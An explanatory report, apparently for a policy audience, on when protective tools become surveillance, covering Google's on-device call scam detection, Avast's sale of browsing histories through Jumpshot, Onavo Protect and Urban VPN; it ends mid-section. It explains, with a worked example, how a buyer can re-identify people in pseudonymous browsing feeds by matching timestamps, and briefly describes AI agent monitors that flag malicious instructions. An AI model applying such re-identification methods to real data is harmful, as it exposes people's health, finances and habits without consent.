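# When protective AI tools become surveillance infrastructure

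## What protective tools read, and when that becomes surveillance

A protective tool is software that reads a person's data to warn of a threat, block it or report it. Scam filters check phone calls and messages. Content classifiers, models that sort text, images or audio into categories such as scam or harmless, check mail, uploads and chats. Agent monitors check AI agents, the programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. They read an agent's instructions, what it opens and what it does, and they flag or block its actions. All of these tools need access to private material, and people with different aims can use the same access. Some companies have sold or reused what their protective products collected, while others have designed products that leave almost nothing to sell. The difference usually lies in details that users never see.

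### One call

Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a call that Majik B., an IT professional in Sunnyvale, California, answered because it seemed to come from his bank. The number looked right, the caller knew his name and address, and the story about a suspicious charge made sense. During the call, his phone displayed a scam warning. He hung up, opened his bank's app and found no fraudulent charge. Google makes both the phone and the filter, so the account is also advertising.

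Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026), in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*, say that caller ID is no longer sufficient, because scammers can make a call appear to come from a number the victim knows. According to Android Authority, Google's warning is triggered by what the caller asks for, such as an urgent transfer, a payment by gift card, a card PIN or a password.

*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that scores raw call audio in ten-second windows and updates its prediction every two seconds. The model ranked a random scam call above a random honest one 95% of the time after ten seconds of audio, 98% after twenty and over 99% after sixty. These figures are probably too high, because the calls were scripts read out by synthetic voices, and on a larger Mandarin benchmark the model classified only 71% of calls correctly.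 In any case, a filter cannot stop after ten seconds, because the scammer may not ask for a PIN until the tenth minute. By then the software has processed everything said before the request, including whatever the victim has read out.

The analysis ran on Majik's phone. Engineers call this on-device processing, meaning that the user's own phone or computer does the work and the content goes nowhere else. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature is off until the user turns it on, and the phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards to alert the other party. Google (2024) adds that nobody can retrieve audio or a transcript after the call. If the software works as described, there is no log for a thief, a court or an advertiser to obtain.

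A developer could also transcribe the call and send the text to a large language model in the cloud. Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits All?*, point out that cloud providers typically log and store what they receive, and that encryption does not solve the problem because the server has to decrypt the text to analyse it. The provider's staff could then read the log, an intruder could steal it, the police could demand it with a warrant, and the provider could sell it. Developers accept these risks to get better accuracy. On full transcripts of real Chinese calls, four large cloud models were right 96 to 98% of the time, while small models that fit on a phone were right only 62 to 79% of the time. The small models were general-purpose ones from 2025 with no special training on scams, so the gap may not last.

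### Why less data is often not enough

Protective tools that read less are less likely to become surveillance, but they also miss some scams. Call metadata (who called whom, when and for how long) can expose a number that dials thousands of strangers, but it contains little about a single targeted call. A blocklist stops only numbers that somebody has already reported, and it doesn't help when a scammer spoofs a bank's number, because nobody would want to block that number.

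Lynch and colleagues describe a cleverer check that doesn't use the conversation. When a contact calls, their phone silently confirms to the recipient's phone that it is making the call. If the confirmation is missing, the recipient gets a warning. But this works only between contacts who both use Google's phone app. Google has a related check for callers who claim to be from financial institutions. A stranger offering a job or an investment tip isn't impersonating anyone whose phone could confirm the call, so a protective tool can judge the call only by what is said.

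Wang and colleagues measured how far one can thin out those words. They gave the same four cloud models five versions of each call:

| What the model received | Share of scam calls caught |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 94–96% |
| Transcript with names and numbers masked | 92–100% |
| Summary written by a small local model | 72–78% |
| Counts of selected keywords | 32–98% |
| Counts of types of personal detail | 6–16% |

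The 98% for keywords overstates how well that model works, because it flagged nearly every call, including honest ones. The results for masked transcripts suggest that a scam filter needs the course of the conversation but not the identities. Masking doesn't guarantee anonymity, though. The researchers checked for leftover personal details with the same kind of software that had done the masking, so the check would miss the same details. Even with every name removed, a conversation about a specific illness in a small village may point to one person. Linking such data back to the person it describes is called re-identification.

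Content classifiers have the same limit. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual techniques for images. Perceptual hashing turns each picture into a short fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints from known material. It still works when a picture has been resized or re-encoded, but it finds only close copies of what is already on the list. A trained model can recognise pictures that nobody has seen before, and this is usually the best approach for text too. Both techniques need unencrypted content, and both produce false positives, which means they flag some harmless content as a threat.

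An agent monitor has to read the most. Suppose an agent asked to settle an insurance claim opens a mailbox, some medical letters and a bank page. Any of these could contain a malicious instruction, and whether sending a file is safe depends on what the file contains and who gets it. A list of forbidden commands would miss both problems. So the monitor needs to see much the same material as the agent, including letters from people who have never heard of either. Economists call this kind of effect a privacy externality, meaning that one person's decision to share data harms or benefits others. An honest caller to a scam-filtered line is in the same position, whether or not a beep signals the filtering.

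### Detecting, storing, reporting, reusing

In the rest of this report, "surveillance infrastructure" means a standing ability to observe identifiable people, which its holder can use for purposes those people did not accept and cannot stop. Reading alone does not meet that definition. Whether a protective tool meets it depends on what happens around the reading, and people debating these tools publicly tend to use the word "scanning" for four separate steps.

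Detecting means analysing audio to produce a score. Storing means keeping the audio, the transcript or the score. Reporting means telling somebody other than the user. Reusing, or secondary use, means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, for example by selling it to a data broker, a company that trades in personal data about people who are mostly not its customers. Majik's phone only detected. A different filter might report without storing, and a company can store call recordings for years without detecting anything. European law makes similar distinctions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, counts collection, storage, use and disclosure each as a limitation of the right to data protection that needs its own justification (EDPS, 2020).

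The steps also change how much harm a mistake does. In the test by Wang and colleagues, one of the four models wrongly flagged about 4% of honest calls when it had the full transcript; the other three flagged none. Half the calls in that test were scams. If only one call in a hundred were a scam, a model with that error rate would give about 96 correct warnings and nearly 400 false ones per 10,000 calls. A user who gets a false warning on their phone taps "Not a scam" and carries on, but if the warnings go to a bank or the police, some 400 people may have to explain themselves.

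### Where the line falls

nadim.computer's *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024) argues that surveillance starts when data, or a report about the data, leaves the user's control. Spam filters have read mail on people's own computers for decades, and photo apps sort pictures by face and place, with little objection. *Europe in ‘last chance saloon’*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, similarly compares checking images before encryption to the malware checks that already run at that point. Defining surveillance this way also has a practical advantage, since an outsider can at least try to test for it by watching what leaves the phone.

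The other view is that the ability to scan is already the danger. Abelson and colleagues, fourteen specialists in computer security and cryptography, make this argument about client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before it is encrypted or sent and usually reports matches to someone else. They argue that once every device has such a scanner, only policy limits it to its first target, and a software update is enough to extend it from pictures to text or speech. They add that users cannot inspect the list of targets, and that governments and litigants will find reasons to lengthen it. Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’* quotes a 2025 letter in which more than 500 scientists similarly argued that detection on the device undermines end-to-end encryption however engineers build it.

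The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Abelson and colleagues explicitly distinguish antivirus software and ad blockers from the systems they criticize, because those products act for the user. A scam filter that warns only its owner looks much more like antivirus software than like those systems. The camps still disagree about how the filter might change in its next version.

That worry is usually called function creep, the gradual spread of a system from its first purpose to others. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that none had analysed it. Koops defines it as a change in the proper work of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Because each extension looks small, no single one seems to be the point at which to object. Koops thinks the term is useful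 because it forces a debate about a change in kind that people had taken for a change in degree. But the term is also pejorative, and using it does not prove that creep is happening. The nadim.computer critique makes this complaint about Google's critics, saying they made a slippery-slope argument without evidence that anyone planned the later steps.

That is a fair demand, but since 2024 it has become easier for protective tools to turn into surveillance. Ball (2026) observes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that mass surveillance used to be limited because agencies collected far more than they could analyse. Language models remove that limit. They probably also make tools easier to retarget. A fingerprint system needs examples of the new material, whereas a model that can follow a conversation may need only a different instruction. So the first view seems right about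 who suffers harm today, but incomplete as a guide to what one should agree to install.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled both ways on police cameras that read every passing number plate, compare it with a wanted list and delete it at once if there is no match. In *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008), the court held that such a check does not interfere with the driver's rights, provided that the deletion is immediate and leaves no trace. In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), it reversed itself by five votes to two and found an interference even without a match. It added that the interference is much lighter when the comparison lasts seconds and nobody learns the data afterwards. Drivers had not chosen those cameras, and someone who switches on a scam filter has a good deal more control. The court's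 position is still usable for protective tools, because it treats detection itself as an interference and judges how serious it is by what happens next.

### Questions to put to a tool

Whether a protective tool becomes surveillance depends on what it reads, where the analysis runs, what data anyone keeps, who receives it, and who pays. On Majik's call, the tool reads the conversation and analyzes it on the phone, nobody keeps or receives any data, and the person who bought the phone pays. A free cloud filter could read the same conversation but differ in the other four respects. Who pays matters because a company that earns nothing from its users has to earn money from someone else, and a store of users' data is an asset.

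European law uses a proportionality test to judge whether an intrusion is justified. The EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) sets out the test in three steps. First, the measure must be appropriate, meaning capable of reaching its goal, which the EDPS remarks is often not hard to show. Second, it must be necessary, and it fails this step if a less intrusive means would reasonably be as effective. Third, it must be proportionate in the strict sense, meaning that the importance of the goal must match the seriousness of the intrusion, which depends among other things on how sensitive the data are and how many people can access them.

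The guidance is for legislators, but its test also works reasonably well for products. In the figures from Wang and colleagues, a cloud filter that receives full transcripts catches nearly all the scams, so it is appropriate. It is harder to justify as necessary, because masked transcripts did about as well without names and account numbers leaving the phone. Summaries are less intrusive still, but they missed roughly a fifth more of the scams, so the necessity test, which asks whether a milder option works "just as effectively", does not require them. Whether to use them anyway is a question for the third step, and measurement cannot settle it.

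Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, developed the theory of contextual integrity. She defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning a flow that follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives an example: most people do not mind if their doctor passes their records to another doctor, but would object strongly if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information passes. Changing any one of them may break a norm, even if the data are the same. Her example is a street camera. Anyone may look at a passer-by, who can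 normally look back, but the camera removes that reciprocity.

On this theory, privacy and security need not conflict. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means stopping information, which people assume when they speak of trading privacy for security. It may be appropriate for a caller's words to reach a program that warns the person he is talking to, and the beep restores some of the reciprocity that the camera removed. The same words have a new recipient when a provider logs them, and they also travel on new terms when a broker lists them for sale. For Nissenbaum, clicking "I agree" does not settle whether those terms are acceptable, because notice and consent are only procedure. The theory is less decisive about tools so new that no norm has formed around them. According to Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, such flows need further evaluation. Someone has to judge whether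 the new practice serves the purposes for which people were talking.

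## Avast: an antivirus company that sold browsing histories

From 2014 until January 2020, the Czech antivirus company Avast sold records of its users' web activity through a subsidiary called Jumpshot. Much of what the public knows about the business comes from the *Complaint* issued in 2024 by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Avast settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The Record's *FTC hits Avast with $16.5 million fine* quotes a spokesperson who disagreed with the FTC's "characterization of the facts". A Czech court has since sided with regulators on the main technical question, whether the records were anonymous.

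### Why antivirus software sees web addresses

A fake bank page can steal a password without putting any file on the computer, so antivirus companies added a check on web addresses to their file scanning. Before a page opens, the software looks up its address in a list of dangerous sites. The list is long and changes constantly, so the simplest design sends every address to the company's server to be checked. Google's phishing warnings send less data. After a year, a company that uses the simplest design and keeps the queries will have a nearly complete record of the web pages each user has opened.

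Avast's browser, browser extensions, phone app and desktop antivirus all collected this kind of data. According to the FTC, they took the addresses of pages and of background resources such as images, the user's search queries, and the values of cookies, which are small labels that websites and advertisers store in a browser to recognise it later. The Czech Office for Personal Data Protection's *Décision n° UOOU-01025/20-94* (March 2022) adds that Avast gave each installation a random identifier and each device an identifier computed from its hardware, which stayed the same after a reinstallation. Avast kept the device's internet address for a month or two, then scrambled it or replaced it with something vaguer, such as a city and country.

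A security company can justify collecting most of this data. Until October 2018, Avast told users in its privacy policies that it collected browsing information only "to ascertain the source of [malware] infection". Few people would have objected if Avast had used the information only for that purpose.

### A security firm becomes an analytics firm

Jumpshot once had an antivirus product that competed with Avast's. Avast bought the company in 2013 and, according to the FTC, relaunched it in early 2014 as an analytics company that sold information about how people behave online. City AM's *Avast to shut controversial data analytics division affecting hundreds of jobs* (2020) quotes Ondrej Vlcek, Avast's chief executive when Jumpshot closed, as saying that Jumpshot started in 2015, when it was becoming apparent "that cybersecurity was going to be a big data game". The FTC's date fits better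 with a data licence agreement between the two companies from August 2014, which the Czech regulator found.

Jumpshot advertised data from more than 100 million consumers and told clients they could see where people went before and after visiting a competitor's site. More than 100 clients bought data, including consulting firms, investment companies, advertisers and data brokers. Ascential's *Strategic investment in Jumpshot Inc* (2019) lists Revlon, Microsoft, Google, Yelp, Condé Nast and TripAdvisor as customers but does not specify what each bought.

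While Avast was supplying its users' browsing records to Jumpshot, it marketed its products to them as privacy protection. It promised that its extensions would block "annoying tracking cookies that collect data on your browsing activities". Its phone app offered to warn users about apps that sent personal data to their own servers, but the FTC says Avast's app did the same. Avast told customers who paid for the premium versions to expect no third-party advertising, but Jumpshot sold their browsing histories along with those of free users.

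Users had little chance of finding out about the sales. In 2015 Avast's chief technology officer explained the arrangement on the company's web forum, which mostly technical users read. Avast also added a notice to the installer of its desktop antivirus, but not to its other products, and it did not notify people who had already installed the software. Jumpshot sold those people's older records as well as their new ones. The phone app shared data with third parties by default, and users had to look for the setting that turned this off. The privacy policy did not mention the sales until October 2018, more than four years after they began.

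### What a buyer received

Jumpshot sold its data as "feeds". One contained search terms and the results people clicked, another contained purchases with prices and sellers, and a third tracked a single product across many shops. The All Clicks Feed was the most detailed and listed every address a person clicked during a browsing session. According to the FTC, many of the feeds showed which pages a person had opened and exactly when, their type of device and browser, and their city. Most feeds also included an identifier that stayed with the same browser over time.

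The identifier lets a buyer sort otherwise unconnected page visits into individual browsing histories. The buyer then needs to identify the person behind each history only once.

Take an invented example. A woman in Dayton, Ohio, orders a pair of boots from an online shop, which records her name, her home address and the time of the order, 20:14:09 on 5 March. The shop also buys a feed that covers all websites. It contains these rows:

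| Browser | Time | Place | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c41 | 5 March, 07:52:30 | Dayton, Ohio | Article on early symptoms of multiple sclerosis |
| 7c41 | 5 March, 20:14:09 | Dayton, Ohio | Order confirmation at the boot shop |
| 7c41 | 6 March, 12:31:05 | Dayton, Ohio | Job advertisement at a rival of her employer |
| 7c41 | 6 March, 23:40:17 | Dayton, Ohio | Forum for people in debt |

The feed contains no names. But suppose the shop takes 2,000 orders a day, spread evenly over 86,400 seconds. On average, 2,000 ÷ 86,400, or about 0.02, other orders would arrive in the same second, so there is roughly a 98% chance that only one customer fits the second row. If the two clocks may differ by up to five seconds either way, the shop has to search an 11-second window, and the chance of a unique match falls to about 78%. Most of the other candidates could be ruled out because they don't live in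 Dayton, and a second order a month later would almost certainly identify her. The shop can then put her name on every row marked 7c41, including the one about multiple sclerosis.

The Czech regulator outlines the same method and points out that the shop would also learn what the customer bought from its competitors. The method works because the shop already has part of the browsing history under the customer's name. So do banks, airlines, newspapers with subscribers and anyone else who asks people to log in.

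A buyer learns more this way when the feed covers more websites. Jumpshot normally limited the All Clicks Feed to one domain. An investment company, for instance, might buy the clicks on the website of a firm it was thinking of acquiring. A match would then expose only what a person did on that site. In December 2017, however, Jumpshot agreed to give Omnicom, an advertising conglomerate, the feed across all domains for half of its users in the United States, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Australia, Canada and Germany. The fee in the first work order was about $2 million a year. Omnicom could also license products made from the data to its own customers.

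Some clients did not need to compare timestamps. Jumpshot's contract allowed Omnicom to translate the browser identifiers into those of Neustar, a data broker, and to match them with LiveRamp, which specialises in linking records about the same person. LiveRamp also had its own worldwide licence from 2017 to 2019. Clients of another Jumpshot product, the Cookie Feed, supplied cookie values and received the matching browsing data, including visits to sites where they could not place a cookie. Lotame, which combines data sets for advertisers, paid Jumpshot a share of what it earned by targeting audiences built from the data.

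Web addresses can also identify people without any matching. In a sample of 100 entries out of trillions, the FTC found a link to a French dating site that included a member's unique ID, as well as Google Maps directions from one location to another. The sample also included entries for a paper on breast cancer symptoms, a half-completed application for student aid, cosplay erotica, and government jobs in Fort Meade, Maryland, with salaries above $100,000.

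Jumpshot's contracts did little to stop this. Some, including the one with LiveRamp, did not forbid clients to re-identify people. Others did, but defined re-identification as attaching personal details such as a home address, which left clients free to attach an advertising profile. Jumpshot did not audit clients to check that they complied. The FTC gives no example of a client linking a name to a browsing history, so how often this happened is unknown, and the people concerned would have had no way of noticing.

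Jumpshot never deleted anything it received from Avast. By January 2020 it held more than eight petabytes (eight million gigabytes) of data going back to 2014. Spread over 100 million users, that is about 80 megabytes each, more than the text of 80 novels.

### Exposure and closure

The Czech regulator was the first to investigate Avast. Its inspector examined the company from July 2018 to March 2019, mainly to compare how it treated the privacy of free and paying users, and concluded that Avast could not show it complied with European data protection law. In July 2019 Avast began asking users for consent to collect and sell their browsing data. According to the FTC, fewer than half of the users asked that year agreed, even though Avast described the data to them as de-identified.

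The business nonetheless seemed to be doing well. On 22 July 2019 Ascential, a British information company, announced that it would buy 35% of Jumpshot. Avast's *Strategic Partnership Transaction* (2019) mentions a ten-year data licence agreement between Avast and Jumpshot.

It lasted about six months. Vumetric's *Difficult season* (2020) reports that in December the security researcher Wladimir Palant found that Avast's Firefox extensions were collecting the web addresses users visited, along with an identifier for each device. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, temporarily removed the extensions from its site, and Senator Ron Wyden questioned the company, according to MediaPost's *Cybersecurity Company Fined For Spying On Users, Selling Clickstream Data*. Google banned the extensions from its Chrome store for breaking a rule that had been in force since April 2016. According to a financial filing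 by Gen (2026), which now owns Avast and also sells monitors for AI agents, the FTC sent Avast a formal demand for documents on 23 December.

In January 2020 the magazines PCMag and Motherboard published a joint investigation. The reporters said they relied on "leaked user data, contracts, and other company documents", as quoted in Flashes & Flames' *Ascential quits Jumpshot* (2020). Avast's shares fell 28% in five days. On 30 January Avast (2020) announced that it would stop supplying data to Jumpshot and wind it down. It said it aimed to mitigate "any perceived conflict of interest" with its security mission, according to London South East's *Avast cuts off data to Jumpshot business after privacy allegations* (2020).

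Avast has since described the closure as voluntary. That is true, since nobody had ordered it, but the FTC's demand had arrived five weeks earlier and Avast's share price was collapsing.

### What the data was worth

Avast's *Business and Trading Update* (2020) gives Jumpshot's results for its last full year, and City AM's *Avast forecasts revenue growth despite data sharing scandal* (2020) gives the cost of exiting the business.

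| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jumpshot's revenue, 2019 | $36 million |
| Jumpshot's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, 2019 | $7 million |
| Ascential's price for 35% of Jumpshot, 2019 | $60.8 million |
| Avast's price for buying that stake back, 2020 | $73 million |
| Avast's one-off cost of closing Jumpshot, 2020 | $15–25 million |
| Avast's payment to the FTC, 2024 | $16.5 million |

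Ascential's price implies a value of about $174 million for the whole of Jumpshot, which had lost $4.6 million before tax in 2018. The payment to the FTC is less than a tenth of that valuation and less than half of Jumpshot's 2019 revenue, but more than twice its earnings that year. Divided among the 100 million users Jumpshot advertised having, the payment comes to about 17 cents each, compared with about 36 cents a year in revenue from each user's browsing.

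These per-person figures are rough. The FTC enforces American law, but the 100 million were spread around the world, and that number comes from an advertisement. In court in Prague, Avast said it had passed on data from 33 million to 54.6 million users. At the higher figure, the payment comes to 30 cents per user.

Jumpshot contributed only about 4% of Avast's $863 million revenue, so it is a little puzzling that a security company would risk its reputation for it. Growth may be part of the reason, because Avast credited Jumpshot with roughly two percentage points of its revenue growth in 2019. The decision backfired when Avast's shares fell 28% in a week. Flashes & Flames describes Avast as a £4 billion company, so shareholders lost more than £1 billion on paper, far more than any regulator has sought.

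### Was the data anonymous?

Avast's main defence was that Jumpshot's clients never learned who the users were. Research Live's *Avast closes down Jumpshot* quotes Avast as saying it had never sold "any personally identifiable information" to outsiders. Avast used an algorithm to find and remove names, email addresses and similar details from the records before sending them to Jumpshot. A 2019 contract also required Jumpshot to replace Avast's identifier for each installation with a number of its own and destroy the original.

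That replacement made it harder to trace a record back to Avast's customer files. But the new number was as persistent as the old one, so each person's records stayed linked, and the matching in the boot shop example would still work.

The FTC answered that Avast had promised something else. In his 2015 forum post, the chief technology officer wrote that Jumpshot's clients would see only aggregated results, and only for websites with at least 20 observed users. A table showing that 4,000 people visited a shop and 300 of them went on to a competitor is very hard to trace to anyone. If Jumpshot had sold only such tables, the objection would have been that Avast reused data without asking, which is much less serious. According to the FTC, Jumpshot sold individual records, and some of its products were meant to let clients link a browsing history to what they already knew about a person.

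The Czech regulator went further and argued that a browsing history is itself enough to identify someone, because hardly anyone else will have visited the same pages in the same order. Avast also still had the original records, so anyone able to compare the two sets could identify people without further help. In the regulator's view the data was at best pseudonymised, meaning that a code had replaced the name but the records still belonged to a single identifiable person. Avast and Jumpshot seem to have seen the problem, since they acknowledged in their contract that the data "may include personal data".

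In its September 2025 judgment (*Rozsudek*), Prague's city court (Městský soud v Praze) agreed that the data was only pseudonymised. Avast had commissioned an expert opinion on whether the regulator's file supported the claim that Jumpshot could identify anyone. The court declined to wait for it, saying that judges decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

Avast's claim is accurate if "personally identifiable" covers only names, addresses and similar details. Users are unlikely to have understood the term that way.

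### What the order forbids

The FTC charged Avast with unfairly collecting, keeping and selling browsing data, failing to disclose the sales, and misrepresenting the data as aggregate and anonymous. It finalized a $16.5 million settlement in June 2024. In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024) called the sum the highest in any privacy case of its kind against a company not already under an order.

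The FTC's *Decision* bars Avast from selling, licensing or otherwise sharing browsing data from its products with third parties for advertising. The ban also covers models and algorithms built from the data, and it applies even if users consent. Avast must not misrepresent why it collects data or how far it anonymises it. It also had to delete everything Jumpshot held, notify users, and set up a privacy programme that outside assessors will review every two years for 20 years.

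With consent, Avast may still use browsing data to advertise other companies' products and may share browsing data from products that do not count as Avast products, which would include a new one launched under another name. The FTC requires the consent request to be separate from the privacy policy and the terms of use, and to name the data and each purpose.

This part of the order does not require consent for other uses. Avast may use browsing data to market its own and co-branded products and, within limits, to measure how well advertising works. The ban covers only advertising and marketing. Selling data to an investment company that wanted to study a takeover target, as some of Jumpshot's clients did, would not obviously violate it, although the sale could still be an unfair practice under general consumer law. Avast may also keep collecting web addresses for security, since the order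 restricts what the company does with them afterwards.

The order is probably weakest on the copies that buyers already have. Avast had to tell them to delete the data and had to send that correspondence to the FTC. AVG's *Information Regarding Avast’s Settlement with the FTC*, a notice from Avast's second brand, confirms that the company has contacted the buyers "to ask that they do the same". But the buyers are not parties to the settlement, and MediaPost notes that the FTC did not accuse Omnicom, LiveRamp or Lotame of wrongdoing.

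### Refunds, fines and lawsuits

In early 2025 the FTC emailed notices to 3,690,813 people who had bought Avast's antivirus software between August 2014 and January 2020 (FTC, 2025). It paid fewer than 3% of them. Nearly $15.3 million went to 103,152 people, an average of about $148 each, and the first payments went out on 2 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *FTC sends $15.3 million in refunds to Avast antivirus customers* (2025). People who had used only the free software could not claim, although Jumpshot had sold their browsing histories too.

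The Czech regulator fined Avast 351 million crowns, about €13.9 million, in March 2022 and confirmed the fine on appeal in April 2024. According to the European Data Protection Board's online notice, *Czech SA imposed fine of 13.9 million EUR* (2024), the regulator considered the offence more serious because Avast is a leading expert in cybersecurity. The decision covers only April to July 2019.

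The Prague court upheld the finding that Avast broke the law but annulled the fine. The head of the regulator had taken the figure of 100 million affected users from Jumpshot's advertising, while accepting Avast's statement that Jumpshot also had other sources of data. The court explained that these positions contradicted each other and that the size of the fine depended on the number of users (Městský soud v Praze, 2025). At the hearing, the regulator had argued that 54 million was too low, because eight petabytes would then mean about 20,000 addresses per user per month. That number is more plausible if the data included background resources, since a single page can load dozens of them.

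Avast has its money back for now, but both sides have appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, and the case was still pending when Gen reported on the quarter to July 2026. Gen has settled a threatened class claim in the United Kingdom for a sum it calls immaterial. In the Netherlands, a foundation called Consumers United in Court sued Avast in March 2024 on behalf of Dutch users. Privacy First's *Mass claim against virus scanner Avast that spied on millions of users* puts their number at five million. Gen disputes the foundation's claim, which is also pending.

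## Onavo Protect and Urban VPN: free privacy tools paid for with data

Avast sold its users' browsing histories to outside buyers. Facebook (now Meta) kept the data it collected through Onavo Protect, a free privacy app it ran until 2019, to inform its own decisions. In 2025 Urban VPN, a free browser extension with millions of users, began copying something more intimate, people's conversations with AI chatbots. Its privacy policy allows the company to share them with an affiliated data broker.

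### What a VPN and a browser extension can see

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts the traffic leaving a phone or computer and sends it to the VPN company's server, which removes that layer of encryption and passes the traffic on to the internet. Riseup, a donation-funded provider, explains that all of a user's traffic goes to its servers first. Websites then see the server's address instead of the user's, and the user's internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. But the VPN company can now see what the internet provider used to see.

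Most websites now encrypt their traffic with the browser, so a VPN company can normally see that someone visited a hospital's website but not which page they opened. It can also often tell which apps someone uses, because each app contacts particular servers. The timing and volume of that traffic show roughly when they used the app and for how long.

A browser extension is a program that runs inside the browser, where it can read pages after the browser has decrypted them. If the user has given it access to every site, it can also read what the user types.

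| Information | VPN company | Extension with access to every site |
|---|---|---|
| Which websites someone visits | Yes | Yes |
| The exact page on an encrypted site | No | Yes |
| Messages to a chatbot's website, and the replies | No | Yes |
| Use of other apps on the device | Yes, roughly | No |
| Browsing while the VPN is off | No | Yes |

Urban VPN Proxy is a VPN in the form of an extension, so the right-hand column applies to it.

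Avast's check on web addresses could not work without the addresses, but a VPN can carry traffic without recording it. The makers of Onavo Protect and Urban VPN therefore needed another reason to collect data, and both told users that the collection was part of the protection.

### Onavo as market research

Facebook bought Onavo, a mobile analytics business, in October 2013, according to the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator. Onavo's free app offered a VPN and, on Android, tools for limiting how much mobile data each app used. Facebook advertised the app with the words "Keep it secret. Keep it safe".

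The most detailed public source on Onavo Protect is the Federal Court of Australia's 2023 judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc*, which rests on facts agreed between two Meta subsidiaries and the regulator. The app collected the phone's unique identifiers, its location, the names of the other apps on it, how often and how long people used each app, and what they did in it. It also collected the exact addresses of the web pages people visited. Many sites were still unencrypted in 2016, which would have made these addresses easier to read. If an Australian user had a Facebook account, Meta could use an algorithm to combine the app's data with the data from that account.

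In internal documents, Meta and Facebook Israel called Onavo Protect "a business intelligence tool". With it, Meta was "able to know nearly everything" a sample of users were "doing on their mobile device".

In August 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Facebook employees had seen in Onavo data that the growth of its competitor Snapchat was slowing. They saw this late in 2016, months before Snapchat's owner disclosed it. They also saw that the slowdown had followed the launch of a close copy of Snapchat's Stories feature on Instagram, which Facebook owns, so Facebook could tell that copying the feature was working.

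A fairly small panel is enough for this. Suppose Facebook wanted to know what share of people open Snapchat on a given day, and the true share was 20%. With a random sample of 100,000 people, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100,000), or about 0.13 percentage points, so a fall from 20% to 19% would be easy to detect. People who install a free VPN are not a random sample, so the estimated share might be wrong, but the trend would still be informative as long as the bias stayed about the same.

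Facebook did not need to identify these people, so aggregated data would be almost as valuable to it. The data collection also harmed competitors, whose customers had unknowingly given Facebook information about them.

When it sued in 2020, the ACCC alleged that Facebook had also used the data to identify companies it might buy. The FTC made a similar allegation in a monopoly case that it lost at trial in November 2025. The agreed facts in the Australian case are vaguer and list only advertising and marketing, product improvements and "commercial strategies" as uses of the data.

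### The Australian penalty

The Australian case concerned the companies' app store listings between February 2016 and October 2017. The listings carried slogans such as "Helps Keep You and Your Data Safe" but did not adequately warn users that their data would be used for other purposes. In July 2023 Justice Abraham ordered Onavo Inc. and Facebook Israel to pay A$10 million each, as they and the regulator had jointly proposed. She dismissed the claim against Meta itself. The parties agreed that Meta had used the data but had played no part in the misleading conduct.

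The parties agreed on several facts that favoured the companies. The VPN worked, the terms of service and privacy policy together disclosed the other uses, Meta used the data in anonymised and aggregated form, and the listings were not deliberately misleading. After the ruling, Meta described the penalty as one "regarding disclosures by the app", in a statement quoted in AdNews' *Meta companies fined 20 million for misleading consumers on data*.

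The judge found the disclosures inadequate because users saw a link to the terms only after downloading the app. The terms were 12 pages long, had no summary and did not disclose that Meta would get the data. To learn that, users had to follow another link to a 10-page privacy policy. One App Store listing disclosed that Onavo "receives and analyzes information about your mobile data and app use", but it presented this as part of how the VPN provided its "layer of protection", so even a careful reader could have misunderstood what the analysis was for.

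Aggregation is a better defence, and it probably spared Onavo's users the kind of exposure that Avast's users faced. But Meta needed individual records to match Onavo data to a Facebook account, and the app collected data from each phone separately, so the aggregation must have come later, in the statistics that Meta's analysts used. The judge also considered it serious that people who chose a VPN for privacy lost the chance to make an informed choice.

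The maximum penalty was A$1.1 million per contravention, and a contravention occurred each time an Australian read one of the listings. Nobody knows how often that happened, but Australians installed the app 271,220 times. Assuming that only half of those installs came from separate people, the judge put the theoretical maximum at more than A$145 billion, which she considered too large to help set the penalty.

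The actual penalty of A$20 million comes to about A$74 an install, or roughly US$50. Avast's settlement with the FTC came to roughly 17 to 30 US cents per user. None of the Australian penalty went to users. Meta's revenue in 2022 was about US$117 billion, so the penalty equalled about an hour's revenue. The judge was still satisfied that it carried enough "sting" not to look like an ordinary cost of doing business.

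### Urban VPN's "AI protection"

Urban Cyber Security, a company registered in Delaware, makes Urban VPN Proxy. According to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), its owner is BiScience, which sells information about online advertising and browsing. In 2025 the extension's store listing promoted a feature called "AI protection". The feature checked users' chatbot prompts for personal data, such as an email address or phone number, and warned users before they sent it. It also checked the chatbot's answers for suspicious links.

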